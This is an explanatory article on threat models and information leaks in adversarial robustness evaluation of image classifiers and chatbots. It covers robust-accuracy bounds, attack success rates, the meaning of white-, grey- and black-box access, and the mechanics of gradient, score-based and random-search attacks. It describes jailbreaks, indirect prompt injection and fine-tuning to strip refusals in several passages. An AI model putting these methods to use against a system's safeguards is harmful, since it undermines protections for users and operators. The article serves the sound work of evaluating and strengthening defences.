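# Threat Models and Information-Leak Controls in Adversarial Robustness Evaluation

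## What a robustness evaluation measures and why the attacker's information matters

An adversarial robustness evaluation tests how well a machine-learning system holds up when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. An ordinary accuracy test counts mistakes on randomly drawn inputs, so it is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs one time in a billion. An attacker instead searches for an input that causes a failure and, having found one, can use it repeatedly.

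Most of the methods began with image classifiers and have since spread to language models. In both settings, the outcome depends heavily on what the attacker knows and can observe about the system. An evaluation therefore needs a threat model, a specification of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted actions and budget. Carlini and colleagues write that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

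### Three parties and two systems

The defender builds or runs the system and claims that it resists some class of attack. The attacker wants the system to fail. The evaluator checks the defender's claim by acting as the attacker under the rules of the threat model. In research the defender and the evaluator are often the same people, which is awkward because they must try as hard to break the defence as they did to build it.

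Two systems serve as running examples. One is an image classifier that sorts small colour photographs into ten categories, such as "cat" or "truck". The other is a hosted chatbot, which runs on a company's servers and which users message over the internet. The company has trained it to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a phishing website.

Both are neural networks, and their behaviour depends on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Given a photograph, the classifier computes a raw score for each category, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the most probable category becomes the answer. The chatbot works in much the same way but chooses from a far longer list. It computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks a token, and repeats.

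A gradient is a list of slopes. For the classifier, it gives how fast the model's error would grow if each pixel became slightly brighter, so anyone who can compute it knows how to change all the pixels at once to increase the error. Computing it exactly requires the model's weights. A query requires only the ability to send an input to the running system and receive some output. The amount of output varies, and some chatbot services return probabilities along with the text. The usual labels "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" indicate how much of this information and access the attacker has.

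An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden output. For example, the classifier might label a photograph of a cat "truck" after a change too small for a person to notice. The perturbation budget is the largest change that the threat model permits. A common budget for small photographs lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Real attackers have little reason to respect such a limit, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it matches real threats poorly. They defend it because it makes the question exact, and because a system that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

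Text has no such natural measure, and attacks on chatbots go by other names. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user tries to get round restrictions on its output. A prompt injection exploits the fact that a chatbot receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single stream. The user may type a message that overrides the company's instructions. In the indirect form, a third party plants the overriding text in a web page that the chatbot reads while working for somebody else.

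### Robust accuracy, and why attacks only bound it from above

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right when each is attacked. In its exact form it is an average, over the test inputs, of correctness under the worst permitted change:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $x_i$ is one of the $n$ test images, $y_i$ is its true label, $D$ is the size of a change and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the classifier labels the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image scores 0 if any change within the budget makes the classifier fail. Leaving the image unchanged is also permitted, so an image that the classifier already gets wrong scores 0. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy,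 which is the accuracy on unaltered images.

Nobody can compute that minimum by trying everything. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and 8 steps either way gives up to 17 settings for each, hence up to $17^{3072}$ variants. Evaluators run attacks instead, and each attack proposes a few candidates. Take ten test images and two attacks, A and B, that keep to the same budget:

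| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 90% |
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 60% |
| Worse of A and B | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 40% |

Accuracy under the stronger attack alone is 60%. Taking the worse result for each image, as Carlini and colleagues and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) both recommend, gives 40%, which is closer to the definition of robust accuracy. The robust accuracy could still be lower, because the failure of two attacks on images 6 to 9 doesn't prove that every permitted change would fail. If a third attack fooled the model on image 6, the figure would drop to 30%. Further attacks can lower the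 figure but cannot raise it, so any finite set of attacks gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Lower bounds come from proofs. If a proof shows that no permitted change to images 8 and 9 can fool the model, robust accuracy is at least 20%, and only image 7 remains undecided. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) uses both upper and lower bounds on models built to allow such proofs. These proofs are impractical for most large networks, and where they exist they cover only the images checked.

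The gap between the bound and the truth can be very large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-attacked several published defences within the same budgets. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, fell from 75% robust accuracy to under 10%, and a denoising defence fell from 75% to zero. A model trained on adversarial examples stayed close to its original 47%. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven worked by making gradients useless to the attacker. One of the seven encoded pixel values in discrete steps, which gradients cannot pass through. Its reported robust accuracy of 80% fell to 30% when Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the steps to compute gradients.

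Researchers responded by standardising the attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods that had lowered almost all the published figures its makers rechecked. *VanillaBench* (2026) still draws on the RobustBench list for 98 models under the 8-step budget on one popular set of small photographs. Using the same attacks makes scores easier to compare, but the scores are still only upper bounds on robustness.

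### Attack success rate

Attack success rate measures the same events from the attacker's side, but researchers use the term loosely. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) describes it as typically the share of attempts that get past a model's safeguards. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that published figures actually give the share of attack *goals* achieved, such as harmful requests answered, and that studies differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. The two definitions give quite different rates for the table above. Attacks A and B made 18 attempts on the nine images that the classifier initially got right. Six of those attempts (33%) succeeded, but they changed the result for 5 of the 9 images (56%).

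With chatbots the difference can decide the result, because a chatbot usually picks its words partly at random and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their jailbreak method reached 89% of its goals on a Llama 2 chatbot, while a rival gradient-based method reached 31%. The rival method got one response per harmful request, while the new method got 392 and kept the one most likely to count as a success. A request that works 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a smaller Llama 2 chatbot 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different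 scorer.

A success rate for attacks on a chatbot therefore means little without the attacker's query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send. The rate also depends on the scorer, usually another language model, that judges which responses count as successes. Scorers miss some successes and count some failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two chatbots on which attacks truly succeed half the time, with a scorer that is 80% accurate on each. If the scorer mostly misses successes on one chatbot and mostly counts failures as successes on the other, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%.

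### What a leak does to the result

A leak, here, is information that reaches someone the rules of the evaluation do not allow to have it. Output that the interface is meant to return is not a leak. If the chatbot service publishes token probabilities, reading them is ordinary query access, and the threat model should list it. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as running time or power use, that depends on secret information and that an attacker can use without cooperation from anyone on the victim's side. A covert channel is an unintended path over which two cooperating programs pass information. For example, a program that holds the test labels could signal them to an attack program on the same machine by keeping the processor busy or idle.

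Leaks cause two different errors. One occurs when real attackers learn more than the tested attacker was allowed to know, so the evaluation overstates robustness. The formula for robust accuracy has no term for the attacker's knowledge. An adversarial example either exists within the budget or doesn't, and information affects only whether the attacker finds it. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's true risk and the risk a given attack reveals "obscurity". Suppose two classifiers both keep 60% accuracy against an attacker limited to queries. The first has a true robust accuracy of 58%. The second has 10%, but its weaknesses are hard to find without gradients. A queries-only test scores them alike, yet if the weights leak, the first loses almost no accuracy and the second loses most of it. The overstatement is therefore worst for the defences that rely most on secrecy.

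A recent defence shows how much a robustness result can depend on one such assumption. In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) protect CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, by adding a correction step when the model is in use. They report about 60% robust accuracy over a wide range of perturbation budgets. They compute their attack using CLIP's full weights but before the correction step, so it does not account for the defence. The figure therefore holds for an attacker with that approach, but not necessarily for one who designs an attack around the correction step, whose code is public. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that does not indicate how the defence will perform against later attacks.

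They do let a defender keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it through queries. Random numbers drawn fresh for each input qualify, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

The other error occurs inside the test. If the attack or the defence under test has access to the true labels, the test data or the scorer, the result measures the leak. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found the classic case in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained image classifiers on adversarial examples made by a one-step method, which uses the true label to compute its change, and then tested them with the same method. Accuracy was much higher on the attacked images than on clean ones, which the definition of robust accuracy rules out. The one-step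 change probably revealed information about the label, which the classifier had learned to use. The effect vanished when they built the examples without the true label. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, later saw the same pattern without supplying true labels, and attributed it to training on one-step examples. Higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones therefore shows that the attack failed, but does not by itself prove that labels leaked.

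A leak inside the test can push the result either way, unlike a leak to outside attackers. A defender who has seen the test images or the exact attack to come can tune the defence to them, which raises measured robustness. An attacker who can consult the scorer can raise measured attack success by looking for responses that fool the scorer instead of responses that do harm. Huang and colleagues, for example, had to filter out responses consisting only of an end-of-text or unknown-word marker, because their scorer had counted them as successful jailbreaks. How much an attack gains from access to the scorer varies. Their method used a separate model to choose among its 392 responses, and when Chouldechova and colleagues let it choose with the final scorer instead, the success rate rose only modestly. This result is only weakly reassuring, because the separate model was already close to a copy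 of the scorer. Huang and colleagues had trained both in the same way, on the same kind of data.

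## What white-box, grey-box and black-box access mean

Whether a piece of information counts as a leak depends on what the threat model already gives the attacker. Researchers usually summarize this with one label. A white-box attacker can see inside the system, a black-box attacker sees at most its inputs and outputs, and a grey-box attacker has something in between. Papers define these labels so differently that the same attacker can count as black-box in one paper and grey-box in another.

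### Two sets of definitions

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, its architecture (the type and arrangement of the network's layers) and its hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training, such as how long to train). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge, and sometimes none. They may be able to query the model but know nothing else about its training. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere between the two. For example, they might know the architecture but not the weights, or know both but not the training data.

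The white-box definition also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they face, because full knowledge of a system includes knowledge of its defences. A test that uses the model's weights but ignores the defence around it is therefore not fully white-box. The attack on ReACT-CLIP left out the correction step, so it was white-box against CLIP but not against the defended system.

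Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, define their attackers formally. They write the making of a model as

$$h \leftarrow \text{train}(\mathcal{H}, X_{\text{train}}, Y_{\text{train}}, r)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the architecture, $X_{\text{train}}$ and $Y_{\text{train}}$ are the training images and their labels, $r$ is the randomness in training, and $h$ is the finished model with its weights. Training is random partly because the weights start at random values, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data give different models. The white-box attacker gets every item in the formula. The black-box attacker gets only the training procedure and the architecture, and can collect fresh examples from the same source as the training data. An "interactive" black-box attacker can also send inputs to the model and see the label it outputs.

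Knowing the training procedure includes knowing any defence that the developer built in through training, so this black-box attacker is grey-box by NIST's definitions. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) calls much the same attacker "translucent-box", meaning one who knows the whole training process but not the trained weights.

Because of this difference, robustness to one kind of black-box attacker does not imply robustness to the other. Tramèr and colleagues' black-box attacker knows how they built the model, which NIST's does not. But they mainly tested a non-interactive version of their attacker, who cannot query the model, whereas NIST's may be able to send many queries.

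Definitions of these terms also disagree about training data. The NIST taxonomy's general definition puts an attacker who has the weights but not the training data in the grey-box range, while its chapter on adversarial examples defines white-box access as full knowledge of the architecture and weights, without mentioning the data. If a company publishes a chatbot's weights but keeps the training data private, the public has grey-box access under the first definition and white-box access under the second. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) give their "pure" black-box attacker some or all of the training data, which their white-box attacker doesn't need. An attacker with a higher level of access therefore doesn't necessarily have everything that an attacker with a lower level has. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*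 offers a sensible solution by holding that, for making adversarial examples, complete knowledge of the finished model is strictly more powerful than knowledge of how it was produced.

### Conflicting uses of "grey-box"

Grey-box access covers any partial knowledge of the system, and its definitions conflict the most. In papers that propose a defence, it often means that the attacker knows the whole network but not the defence. *DAFAR* (2021), which adds a detector for adversarial examples to a classifier, uses the term this way, as do *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) and *Adversarial Defense based on Structure-to-Signal Autoencoders* (2018). The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same definition, except that the attacker also has the training data.

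*The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) applies "grey-box" to three different attackers. SHIELD is a defence that processes an image before passing it to a group of models. One grey-box attacker knows the architecture and every detail of the defence, but not the weights. Another, taken from SHIELD's original evaluation, knows only the architecture.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, describe a grey-box attacker who knows the architecture, the weights and the method of defence, but not the defence's own parameters. A later passage describes the grey-box attacker as unaware that any defence exists, which makes the paper's grey-box results hard to interpret. Some surveys require much less knowledge. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a grey-box attacker may know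 the architecture but not the weights, or may only have data similar to the training data. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021), which covers systems such as brain–computer interfaces, knowing part of the training data is enough.

| What "grey-box" means in | Architecture | Weights | Training data | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAFAR* | Known | Known | Not stated | Unknown |
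| *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* | Known | Known | Not stated | Unknown |
| *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* | Known | Known | Known | Unknown |
| *The Efficacy of SHIELD*, moderate version | Known | Unknown | Not stated | Known in full |
| *The Efficacy of SHIELD*, strictest version | Known | Unknown | Not stated | Unknown |
| Wang and colleagues, main definition | Known | Known | Not stated | Method known, parameters unknown |
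| *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, first example | Known | Unknown | Not stated | Not stated |
| *Physiological Computing* | Not stated | Not stated | Partly known | Not stated |
| Vassilev and colleagues, one of several versions | Known | Known | Unknown | Not stated |

An attacker who has the weights without knowing the defence can compute exact gradients for the network but may target the wrong system. An attacker who knows the defence but lacks the weights can build a copy of the whole system, but the attack works only if the original fails on the same inputs as the copy. A defence could easily stop one attacker and not the other, yet a paper that tested against either one would report its result as "grey-box robustness".

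*Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey of attacks on malware scanners, concludes that anyone presenting a grey-box attack must show what the attacker does and does not know about the model and its training data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) makes the same point about the term "black box". It also asks whether the attacker or the defender moves first, which the colour labels leave out. If the defender commits to a design before the attacker chooses a method, the defence has to withstand methods nobody has thought of yet.

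### How data and feedback divide the black-box setting

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt to subdivide black-box access. Their paper, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorts them by what was available to each attacker.

The first question is whether the attacker can try inputs on the target before sending the final one. Someone who writes malware to get past a victim's scanner may have no way to query that scanner. If queries are possible, the next question is what the target returns. A classifier may return only its chosen label, as when a face-recognition program answers "match" or "no match". It may instead return confidence scores for the few most likely labels, or for every label.

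The remaining two dimensions describe auxiliary data, which the attacker holds at the start. Its quality is how much it overlaps with the kind of data used to train the target, in the images, the labels or both. Its quantity is sufficient if the attacker can train a useful model on it. That model can serve as a surrogate, which stands in for the target while the attacker prepares an attack. Attackers can also download a surrogate that someone else has trained, and so benefit from training data they have never seen. Suya and colleagues record these attackers as having no data of their own, but rate data quality by what the downloaded model was trained on.

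Three levels of data quality, two of data quantity and four kinds of access (no queries, or queries with one of three kinds of feedback) make 24 combinations. Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them, including all eight in which the attacker has plenty of data that overlaps only partly, or not at all, with the target's. They consider this case perhaps the most relevant in practice, because anyone can gather many roughly similar images online but few people can access a company's private training set. They found only one attack designed for services that return the top few scores, although commercial services commonly do so. Testing a classifier with the standard black-box attacks therefore mostly covers attackers who have either very little data or implausibly good data.

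The amount of feedback an attacker receives greatly affects its success rate. With 10,000 queries per image, the best attack that saw only labels succeeded on 20% of attacked images, while attacks that saw every score succeeded almost always. For attackers who see only the top label and its score, Suya and colleagues adapted a leading method, the Square Attack, and easily beat the one existing attack designed for that setting. Yet a method that used only the label did better still over most of the range they tested, despite having less information. An attacker can always ignore the score, so revealing it cannot have made the target safer. Researchers hadn't found a good way to use it, which is a reason to run attacks from more restricted settings as well.

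Mismatched information can also make a new attack look better than it is. ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack needed 2,317, but much of that advantage came from four surrogate models that only ODS-RGF had. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first crafted adversarial examples on the surrogates, then used queries only on the images for which those examples failed against the target. The Square Attack's average fell to 117 queries, and it succeeded on all the attacked images, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

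### Stating each item separately

Most of this confusion goes away if the threat model lists what the attacker has instead of labelling the access white-box, grey-box or black-box. Nine items cover the common cases: the architecture, the weights, the training data, the defence, the randomness, the system prompt, the type of output returned, the number of queries and the computing power.

Some of these need more than a yes or no. A deployed system often consists of several models, and the attacker may have the weights of some but not others. An attacker may also have only part of the training data. Mahmood and colleagues tested the same defences against attackers who had 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of it. Knowledge of a defence has at least three levels: knowing that it exists, knowing how it works, and knowing the exact values of its parameters. The contradiction in Wang and colleagues' paper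 came from confusing the first level with the second.

In Tramèr and colleagues' formula, "randomness" means the randomness of training, which is finished before any attack. The word can also refer to the random numbers that some defences draw each time they process an input, for example to shift or resize an image. Athalye and colleagues' white-box attacker knows the complete classifier and defence and the distribution of these numbers, but not the numbers themselves, and so can prepare for the average case but not for a particular draw.

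The system prompt applies only to chatbots. It contains standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful financial assistant", that a company places before the user's message. The model processes both as one text, so its gradients depend on both. Someone who has downloaded the weights but doesn't know the prompt computes gradients for a slightly different input from the one the live system receives.

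The NIST taxonomy distinguishes how much output a chatbot service returns from how much control it gives users over that output. A service may return only text, or it may also return token log probabilities or several alternative answers. It may let users set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, or add a fixed amount to the logits of tokens they choose. All of these are forms of "query access", so a threat model that specifies only "query access" omits most of the important details.

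Threat models often omit the attacker's computing power, perhaps because the attacker uses it out of sight of the target. Suya and colleagues measured its effect on transfer attacks, which an attacker computes on a surrogate and then uses on the target. Researchers usually compare these attacks after a fixed number of steps, although a real attacker has no reason to stop there. The success rate of MIDI-FGSM rose from below 20% of attacked images to nearly 80% when it ran for long enough, which still took less time than 40 steps of a rival attack. MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than another attack, SMI-FGSM, when both took the same number of steps, but better when both had 30 minutes for each batch of images.

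The threat model must also state what the attacker may change, which the NIST taxonomy lists separately from what the attacker knows. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights, or documents that a chatbot will read, as in indirect prompt injection.

### Four cases that do not fit the labels

The table below fills in the nine items for four systems. The entries are assumptions about a typical version of each system, and a real threat model would replace them with facts.

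| | Downloadable chatbot behind a secret filter | Hosted chatbot that returns token probabilities | Encrypted classifier on the attacker's own machine | Hosted chatbot that customers can retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Known for the chatbot, secret for the filter | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Weights | Known for the chatbot, secret for the filter | Secret | Secret | Secret, but the attacker can alter them |
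| Training data | Secret | Secret | Secret | Secret, apart from the attacker's own additions |
| Defence | Refusal training open to study, filter secret | Secret | None | Secret |
| Randomness | Attacker controls it on a private copy only | Company controls it | None | Company controls it |
| System prompt | Secret | Secret | None | Secret |
| Output | All logits from the private copy, text or a blocked reply from the service | Text and the probabilities of the likeliest tokens | Scores for every category | Text |
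| Queries | Unlimited on the private copy, limited on the service | Limited | Unlimited | Limited |
| Computing power | Enough to run the chatbot | An ordinary computer | The machine itself | An ordinary computer, since the company does the retraining |

The downloadable chatbot is white-box and the filter in front of it is black-box, which matches the grey-box setting in *DAFAR* and *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness*, where the attacker has the network but not the defence. This setting suits a company that runs somebody else's published chatbot behind its own filter. It seems odd for an image classifier, because a thief who can copy the weights can presumably copy the defence code next to them. The chatbot's attacker can develop attacks on a private copy and query the live service only to find out what the filter blocks. An evaluator who tests the whole service through queries alone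 therefore underestimates the attacker's access, and one who tests the chatbot without its filter is testing a different system from the one the company runs.

A chatbot that returns token probabilities is black-box by NIST's definition, since the attacker knows nothing about its training. In Suya and colleagues' scheme, it belongs with services that return the top few scores. Tramèr and colleagues describe two black-box attackers, but both know the architecture and see at most the chosen label, so the chatbot fits neither description. They note that scores would let an attacker estimate gradients, which is a good reason to record the type of output, since a reader might otherwise assume that "black-box" means the attacker sees only text.

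The encrypted classifier is an example from Suya and colleagues. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine, so the machine's owner can run the model but cannot read its weights. This is black-box access with no query limit. Someone with physical access to the machine can also measure its timing and power use, so the threat model has to specify whether the attacker may do this.

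In the last case, customers can pay to have the hosted chatbot trained further on their own examples (fine-tuning). The attacker knows no more than a black-box attacker but can change the model's weights, and Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers have used fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe what an attacker knows, so they don't capture this ability to change the model.

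### Kerckhoffs's principle

The usual guide to how much access the attacker should get is a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how it works, provided that the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning, arguing that the evaluator should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. This includes black-box threat models, in which the attacker may lack the weights but should still know the defence algorithm. Relying on a secret design instead is called "security through obscurity".

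There are good practical reasons for the rule. Designs leak because engineers change jobs and companies publish papers, and an attacker can often guess a defence from a short list of well-known ones. The defender can easily replace a key but can't make a leaked design secret again. White-box tests also have a scientific advantage. They allow the strongest attacks and so, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), give the most accurate measure of a defence. The paper adds that researchers could adopt white-box testing so widely because they publish the code and weights of their defences.

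It is less clear what the key is in a neural network. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* in effect treats the weights as the key. Its translucent-box attacker lacks only the weights, which the paper considers consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. Carlini and colleagues give the attacker the weights too. The secrets they let a defender keep are small and replaceable, and a large model's weights would hardly qualify, because training a new set is expensive and an attacker can recover some of the model's behaviour by querying it. The translucent-box test is still useful, and *Random Spiking* defends it as a worthwhile intermediate goal until someone has a defence that withstands white-box attackers.

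### Attackers who know less

Many researchers reply that real attackers rarely know so much. Wang and colleagues observe that service providers protect their models well, so an attacker normally has neither the weights nor the architecture. *DAFAR* likewise cites commercial secrecy and the way companies package their products. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interface ordinary users have. Tramèr and colleagues regard white-box robustness as the ideal, but describe black-box robustness as a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models.

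This argument is convincing for the weights of a closed product but less convincing for the defence. Wang and colleagues and *DAFAR* both proposed defences and relied on tests that hid part of the defence from the attacker. Wang and colleagues also set the white-box case aside partly because such attacks are "nearly impossible to defend". That may be true, but it doesn't show that white-box attackers are rare. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* gives the insider as a realistic example.

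A better argument for testing weaker attackers is that real attackers try to limit their effort. Suya and colleagues cite an analysis of real attacks by Apruzzese and colleagues, which found that attackers prefer cheap, effective methods that are easy to automate, and that they care about the total effort. If a defence lengthens an attack from a few minutes to several weeks, most attackers will choose another target, even though the defence would still fail a white-box test. A company deciding what to fix first needs to know what low-effort attacks can achieve.

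The choice of attacker also determines what the evaluator may conclude. A successful attack shows that any attacker with at least the same knowledge and access could succeed. If somebody jailbreaks the chatbot with 50 ordinary messages, somebody who can send the same messages and also has the weights could do it too. An attack that required the weights shows that the system has a weakness, but not whether an outsider would find it. If an attacker with full knowledge fails after a serious effort, that is evidence that weaker attackers would fail too. But if an attacker with 50 messages and no other information fails, that is little evidence about one with 5,000.

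Carlini and colleagues write that a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but Mahmood and colleagues argue that this does not always hold in machine learning. Carlini and colleagues are right about true robust accuracy, which is the same for every attacker. The objection applies to measured robust accuracy, which depends on the attacks used, because a gradient-based attack can fail where a gradient-free one succeeds.

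Tramèr and colleagues found a case in which an attack worked better without the classifier's weights than with them. They attacked an image classifier trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack, using 10,000 test images. The classifier got 26.6% of the images wrong when they used its own weights to compute a one-step change, and 36.3% wrong when they computed the change in the same way on a different, undefended model. A white-box attacker can also use the second method, so the white-box error rate is at least 36.3%, and the 26.6% figure came from an incomplete test. Athalye and colleagues treat any result of this kind as a sign that the defence is obscuring its gradients.

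An evaluator who wants to claim white-box robustness also has to run black-box attacks. Most papers had concentrated on white-box attacks when Mahmood and colleagues tested nine defences against black-box ones. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

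## How attacks use each kind of access

Black-box attacks can succeed where white-box attacks fail because the two search differently. An attacker with the weights computes the gradient and follows it. An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient, or try random changes and keep the ones that help. If the service returns only a label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. An attacker who can't query the classifier at all has to prepare the attack on a surrogate model and hope it also works on the target.

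### Gradients

An attacker with the weights runs the photograph through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. A backward pass then works from the loss through each layer to the pixels and calculates how fast the loss changes with each input value. One pass does this for all 3,072 input values of a 32-by-32 colour photograph. It takes only a few times as long as classifying the photograph, however many values there are.

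The standard attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\left(x^{(t)}+\eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its true label, $L$ is the loss, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every input value moves up or down by $\eta$. The projection $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ moves any value outside the perturbation budget back to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a colour value that starts at 100 and whose slope stays positive goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays there. To get a particular wrong label, such as "truck", the attacker uses the loss for "truck" and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

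The one-step method that Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained against applies the same update once, with a step as large as the whole budget. Smaller repeated steps usually work better because the slopes change as the image changes. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how long the attack took to settle.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) can get stuck at a point where every small change to the input lowers the loss, even though a larger change would raise it. Evaluators therefore run it several times from random starting points within the perturbation budget. PGD also relies on gradients that lead towards wrong answers, and some defences remove these gradients.

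### Scores

If the service returns a probability for every label, the attacker can compute the loss of any image they send, but they can't run a backward pass. They can still measure each slope by changing one input value slightly in both directions:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+\sigma e_i)-L(x-\sigma e_i)}{2\sigma}$$

Here $e_i$ changes only the $i$-th input value and $\sigma$ is a small number. This is the two-sided finite-difference estimate, and it takes two queries per input value. One gradient for the small photograph therefore takes 6,144 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take 122,880. An attacker with the weights can run the same 20 steps with 20 backward passes and no queries. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of input values, which *Prior Convictions* (2018) calls prohibitive for this basic version of the attack. At 299 by 299 pixels, one estimate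 takes 536,406 queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, cut the cost by changing all the input values at once in random directions. They adapted a method called natural evolution strategies (NES), which *Output Randomization* (2021) writes in this form, apart from the order of the terms:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

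Each $u_i$ is a random pattern of changes covering the whole image. The attacker uses two queries to measure the slope along each pattern, and the formula adds up the patterns, weighting each by its slope. The attacker also chooses $m$, the number of patterns. Using 50 patterns takes 100 queries, whatever the size of the image.

The resulting estimate is very rough. With 50 patterns and 3,072 input values, it typically points about 83 degrees away from the true gradient, where 90 degrees would mean no information. PGD can still use it, because each step gains a little on average and the errors of different steps partly cancel. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that the attack forced a randomly chosen wrong label on 99.6% of 1,000 small photographs. It used 4,910 queries per photograph on average,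 fewer than one full two-sided gradient estimate requires. The perturbation budget was about 13 on a 0 to 255 scale, which is looser than the common budget of 8.

Random search doesn't estimate slopes at all. The best-known example comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. The attack first covers the photograph with thin vertical stripes, raising or lowering the colours in each stripe by the full budget. It then repeats these steps:

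1. Pick a square at a random position in the image.
2. Push each colour inside the square to its highest or lowest permitted value, at random.
3. Query the classifier, and compare the true label's score with the highest score of any other label.
4. Keep the change if the true label's lead has shrunk, and undo it otherwise.

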